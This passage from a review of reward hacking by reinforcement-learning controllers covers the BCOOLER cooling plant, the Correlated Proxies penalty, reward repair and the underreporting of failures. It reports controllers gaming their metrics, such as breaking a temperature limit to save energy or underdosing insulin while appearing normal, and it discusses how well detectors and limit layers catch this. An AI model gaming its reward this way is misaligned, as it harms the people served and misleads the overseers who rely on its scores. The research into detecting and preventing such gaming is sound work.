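Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, much as engineers compared BCOOLER's choices with the old rules. They scored each method by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, where guessing would score 50%, and every method fell below 60% on at least one task. These scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but none of the methods looks reliable enough to use alone.

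### Restraining the learner or repairing the reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under familiar behaviour. The paper measures this correlation, *r*, in the situations produced by an existing "base policy", such as a model of ordinary human driving. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy.

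This test is stricter than the definition of gaming used for the field cases. For example, a cooling controller might save 10% through better control and another 3% by breaking a temperature limit. The extra 3% comes from gaming, but if the owner is still better off than with the old rules, the policy as a whole doesn't count as reward hacking.

To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize

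proxy return − λ √χ², where λ = σ √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among states and actions. The restraint is weaker when the proxy is better. For example, √(1 − r²) is 0.6 when *r* is 0.8, and 0.31 when *r* is 0.95.

As a simplified example, suppose a plant's old rules let the water exceed 46 °F for 1% of the time. If a new controller does so for 2% of the time, √χ² is about 0.1, but at 20% it is about 1.9. The controller therefore needs much more extra reward to offset the penalty for a large departure from familiar conditions than for a small one.

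The table shows each policy's score on the intended goal. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the restraint | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the intended goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

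Optimizing the proxy without the restraint was disastrous in all three simulators. With the restraint, the policy beat the base policy in all three, achieving about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin simulators but only 11% in the epidemic simulator. Avoiding unfamiliar conditions also rules out some good strategies.

A more common restraint compares the two policies' actions in each state, but not their cumulative effect. It failed to improve on the base policy in the epidemic and insulin tests. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step can look almost normal by this measure while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

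These results make the restraint look easier to use than it is. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one that scored best on the intended goal. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody can choose the strength this way when the intended goal is unknown. They also found that the restrained policies still entered situations the base policy had never produced, because the network meant to detect such situations had too little training.

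Liu and colleagues instead train the policy for the worst goal that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method did better than the earlier one on these worst-case goals and remained competitive on the actual goals. But the scores exclude runs in which a policy entered situations the base policy never had, where a flawed reward is most dangerous. Liu and colleagues reported separately how much time each policy spent in such situations.

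Another approach is to correct the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly have a judge choose between the behaviour of the new policy and that of a reference policy, and learn a correction from those choices. This should suit people who, like BCOOLER's facility managers, struggle to write down every rule. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in every simulator. However, the judge was a program rather than a person, and it chose according to the intended goal, with some random error. In the insulin simulator, results eventually got worse again as training on the repaired reward continued.

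*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a faulty sensor on a walking robot. When the robot hits the ground hard while moving fast, the sensor malfunctions and adds ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learner trained with the fault did worse at the intended task than one trained without it. The researchers could tell because they had the correct reward for comparison, whereas BCOOLER's engineers had only two thermometers that disagreed.

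### Few commands and a short horizon

Liu and colleagues call reward hacking "alarmingly common in real-world deployments", but the studies they cite cover subjects such as social media and health-care risk scores, not machinery. Cases from physical plants are lacking, perhaps partly because their controllers have little opportunity to game anything.

BCOOLER had 12 commands and looked three five-minute steps ahead, or 15 minutes. The insulin simulator also uses five-minute steps, but each run has 5,760 of them, or 20 days, which is long enough for a learner to discover strategies whose benefits build up slowly. BCOOLER compared up to about 100,000 sets of commands at each step, but it didn't plan sequences of commands. It also had to change each setpoint in fixed increments because the equipment couldn't follow finer adjustments. The traffic results suggest that coarse commands like these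 can reduce gaming.

Small neural networks are a less convincing explanation, because BCOOLER's networks weren't unusually small. They had layers of 128 units, while the trusted policy's network in the slip-road test had a single layer of four. The networks did different jobs, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

A controller with a short horizon can still game its metric in simple ways. Raising a setpoint from 45 to 47 °F saves energy within minutes, and so would warming a data hall to improve its PUE. Limited opportunity can explain the absence of elaborate gaming by cooling controllers, but not the shortage of simple cases.

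### Limits and operators

Another possibility is that controllers attempt harmful actions, but limits and people stop them. Every physical system described here has some such protection. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, finds that RL rarely replaces the old control system completely. Even when a learner commands the equipment directly, its commands still pass through a layer of limits, and adding penalties to the reward doesn't remove the need for that layer.

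If these protections stopped many failures, the plants' logs should contain many blocked commands and cut-outs, but operators have published very few counts. Part of this would be easy to measure for BCOOLER, whose software could record every five minutes whether the filter had removed the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use. The more often it did, the more the controller's good behaviour would depend on the limits on future readings.

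Limits also stop only the failures that their designers foresaw. The 17 °C minimum in the Indiana house didn't prevent the complaints at 18 °C. Laidlaw and colleagues point out more generally that constraints move the problem from choosing a reward to choosing the constraints. In BCOOLER's plant, for example, the controller used the 47 °F setpoint to get as close to the pipe limit as it could.

### Failures that nobody published or measured

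Some failures may be unpublished. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that surprising behaviour by AI systems usually circulates as anecdotes among researchers and seldom reaches formal publications. They collected 26 such anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. This shows that researchers can know about a case for years without publishing it, but it doesn't mean that 60% of all cases go unreported, because the team was looking for new ones.

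Plant operators have even less reason to publish. Many accounts of deployed controllers come from the companies that built, sold or used them, and Amazon withheld all its live results. Authors also may not classify an event as a failure. Luo and colleagues described the 47 °F setpoint in an appendix about improvements, so a search for reported failures would miss it.

Gaming can also go unnoticed even when everyone reports honestly, because it improves the score people are monitoring. To detect it, someone has to measure the goal separately, for example by adding a second thermometer, putting a meter in the next room or asking the occupants, and few of the field trials did this.

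A ruined chiller or a motorway collision would be hard to overlook, so the lack of such events in the published trials is some evidence that allowing these controllers only a few commands and setting firm limits has kept them reasonably safe. The lack of reported mild gaming is much weaker evidence, because water that is 2 °F too warm, or heat taken from the next office, would be recorded as the same success as a real energy saving.

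Dharna and colleagues have set up a public collection where anyone can submit further anecdotes. For plant controllers, an incident report would be most useful if it included the command, the reward at the time, the independent measurement that exposed the problem, and whether a person or an automatic check caught it. Operators would also need to publish the total hours their controllers had run, because ten incidents would be alarming in a week at one plant but might compare well with the old rules over a year across a thousand plants.
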